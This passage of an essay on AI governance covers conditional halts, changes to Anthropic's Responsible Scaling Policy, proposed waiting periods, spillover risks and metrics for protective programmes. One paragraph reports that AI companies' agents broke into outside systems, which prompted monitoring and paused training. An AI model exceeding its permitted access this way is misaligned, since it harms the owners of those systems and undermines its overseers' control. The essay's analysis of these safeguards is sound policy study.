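Some rules halt a dangerous step until a protective one is ready. They need no forecast, because if everyone obeys, the protection comes first whatever the dates, but getting everyone to obey is difficult. Sandberg surveyed past bans and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides. Bans on human cloning have held mostly because there is little demand. American controls on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. Training the most advanced AI models needs visible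 data centres, but demand is enormous and many companies decide separately. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of obeying a halt, the chance that all ten obey is only 35%. A protective project, by contrast, needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

Anthropic wrote the first such rule for AI models into its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and the company committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. A footnote allowed an exception, at first only in an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version let the company lower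 its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes a similar clause in one company's framework, which applies if a rival releases first.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. But stronger protection against model theft by foreign states became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also loosened its rule on automated AI research. Before, it had to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could do the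 work of an entry-level researcher. The threshold is now AI that fits two years of past progress into one, and the written explanation is only recommended.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and a promise to take a step so damaging to its business gives a company a reason to deny that its model has reached the threshold. But a real pause would have been convincing evidence of danger and might have led governments to act. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists what the old rules achieved, including safeguards that Anthropic put in place and frameworks that other companies copied, but adds that some requirements changed when they became inconvenient. Conditional rules have so far worked when the protective step was manageable for the company and weakened when it threatened the company's position.

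Companies slowed some work later in the year, after their agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI began rewriting its framework and introduced monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Anthropic did the same, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On a Saturday in September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

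In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that would include a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly better model to improve the capabilities of its successors. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The rule covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers can study the model in the meantime. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

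*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these measures would delay AI, assuming companies kept up the waiting periods throughout. The last column applies each delay to the example with means in 2030 and 2032 and a correlation of 0.9.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Rise in the chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | 2 points |
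| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Half a point |
| Six-week delay to one model's main training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Less than a tenth of a point |

The training delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. All three effects look tiny partly because the dates in the example are so uncertain. If the means were six months apart and each standard deviation were one year, the protective capability would again have a 13% chance of coming first, but a two-month delay would raise it to 23%. Short delays therefore matter much more when both thresholds are close, as automated AI research now seems to be.

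Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He also expects rules based on whether a model is "safe enough" to produce endless disputes, because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He favours limits on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while calling for restraint, which encourages others to race too.

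IFP offers a compromise in its 2026 recommendations on automated AI research. The government would name the activities that pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power out of that activity and into safety research, defences or the wider use of existing AI. This would combine a halt to the risky activity with more resources for protective work, so dangerous capabilities would arrive later and protective ones sooner. There is no agreement yet on where to set the thresholds.

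### Reasons to doubt that it will work

Work on a protective technology can speed up the dangerous one. Bostrom had this worry about copying human brains into computers. Something similar has happened in alignment, where safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback to make models do what people wanted, and the method also turned language models into popular commercial chatbots.

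Spillover reduces the benefit but may not cancel it. If a programme brings the protective capability forward by a year and the dangerous one by six months, the chance that protection comes first rises from 13% to 20% in the example with a correlation of 0.9. Without spillover, it would rise to 29%. If the dangerous capability moves forward by 18 months, the chance falls to 8% and the programme does harm. Masks and software updates have very little spillover, while research that makes models follow instructions better has a lot. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought promoting brain copying made more sense for someone who expected it to arrive close in time to AI. The table at the start of this section supports his view, since the second year of progress adds more to the odds than the first.

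General-purpose models may also deliver both capabilities on the same day. Moonshot's model became much better at hacking even though the company was trying to prevent it, and the same general skills would have helped it to repair software. When this happens, nobody can do much about the order in the laboratory, but people can still influence who gets the model first, who has working tools and how quickly repairs reach users. If progress on the two capabilities is highly correlated, each year that one gains on the other matters more but is harder to achieve, because most things that speed up one also speed up the other. Planners should expect to gain more from working on access, tools and the delivery of repairs than from steering research.

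Commercial pressure could overwhelm all of this. IFP estimated in 2025 that safety research made up about 2% of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year, and it conceded that almost any public project looks small beside private investment. Small sums go a long way where companies see no profit, such as in stockpiling masks or paying volunteers to repair software, because there is no private spending to compete with. They are much less effective at slowing down a company's main product, as Anthropic's change of policy showed. Amodei believes that competition can also help. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic's safety practices, those companies become interested in the same practices.

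Slowing AI could also delay treatments that save lives. IFP cites a list of medical technologies, including vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. If a slowdown in AI held all of them back by one month, about 300,000 people would die who could have lived. But most of these technologies are limited more by trials and funding than by AI progress, and doctors and scientists could still use existing models during a waiting period on AI research. The figure is therefore a strong argument against broad halts but a weaker one against narrow ones. It is also a reason to develop protections sooner where possible, since that doesn't delay medical technologies.

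### Choosing a method and knowing when to stop

The method should depend on what is holding up the protective work. If a design is finished but there is no factory to make it, a guaranteed purchase will help. If researchers have no way to measure progress, they need a benchmark. If a defence works but nobody has installed it, more research is the wrong thing to fund. A halt makes sense only when a few visible organisations control the dangerous step and the protective work can continue without them.

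The planner can then compare the programme's cost with the exposure it would remove. If each year of exposure costs a country $500 million, bringing the protection forward by a year is worth about $300 million when the dates are independent and $400 million when their correlation is 0.9. The two figures are close, so a planner who can't estimate the correlation can still judge whether the programme is worth its price.

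It is best to write down a sign of success and a stopping point before spending anything. Otherwise, people who depend on a programme will find reasons to continue it. The numbers below are examples to adapt.

| Method | Sign that it is working | Point at which to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or guaranteed purchase | A product passes the agreed test on schedule | Two missed deadlines, or other buyers now pay for it |
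| Data sets and benchmarks | Protective scores rise faster than dangerous ones | Both rise equally for a year |
| Reserved computing or early access | Safety teams use it and produce methods that pass a held-back audit | They leave most of it unused for six months |
| Lengthening the adaptation buffer | Defences reach their target before open-weight models catch up | Equivalent models are freely available |
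| Faster adoption by defenders | The share of protected organisations rises each quarter | Faulty installations do more harm than the attacks they prevent |
| Leaving material out of training | The dangerous score falls while useful scores hold | Users restore the skill cheaply within weeks |
| A conditional halt | Protective work speeds up during the wait | Rivals pass the threshold anyway, or the protection passes its test |

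Any sign that an effort is working has to measure relative progress, because AI may be improving everything at once. A foundation that pays open-source maintainers to repair flaws should compare them with similar unfunded projects. If the funded projects aren't repairing flaws at least twice as fast as the others after six months, a shortage of money was probably not the main obstacle, and the foundation could pay for automatic updates instead. If attackers reach their threshold in the meantime, the foundation has failed to change the order, but it should keep going as long as each month of work still removes enough exposure to justify its cost.
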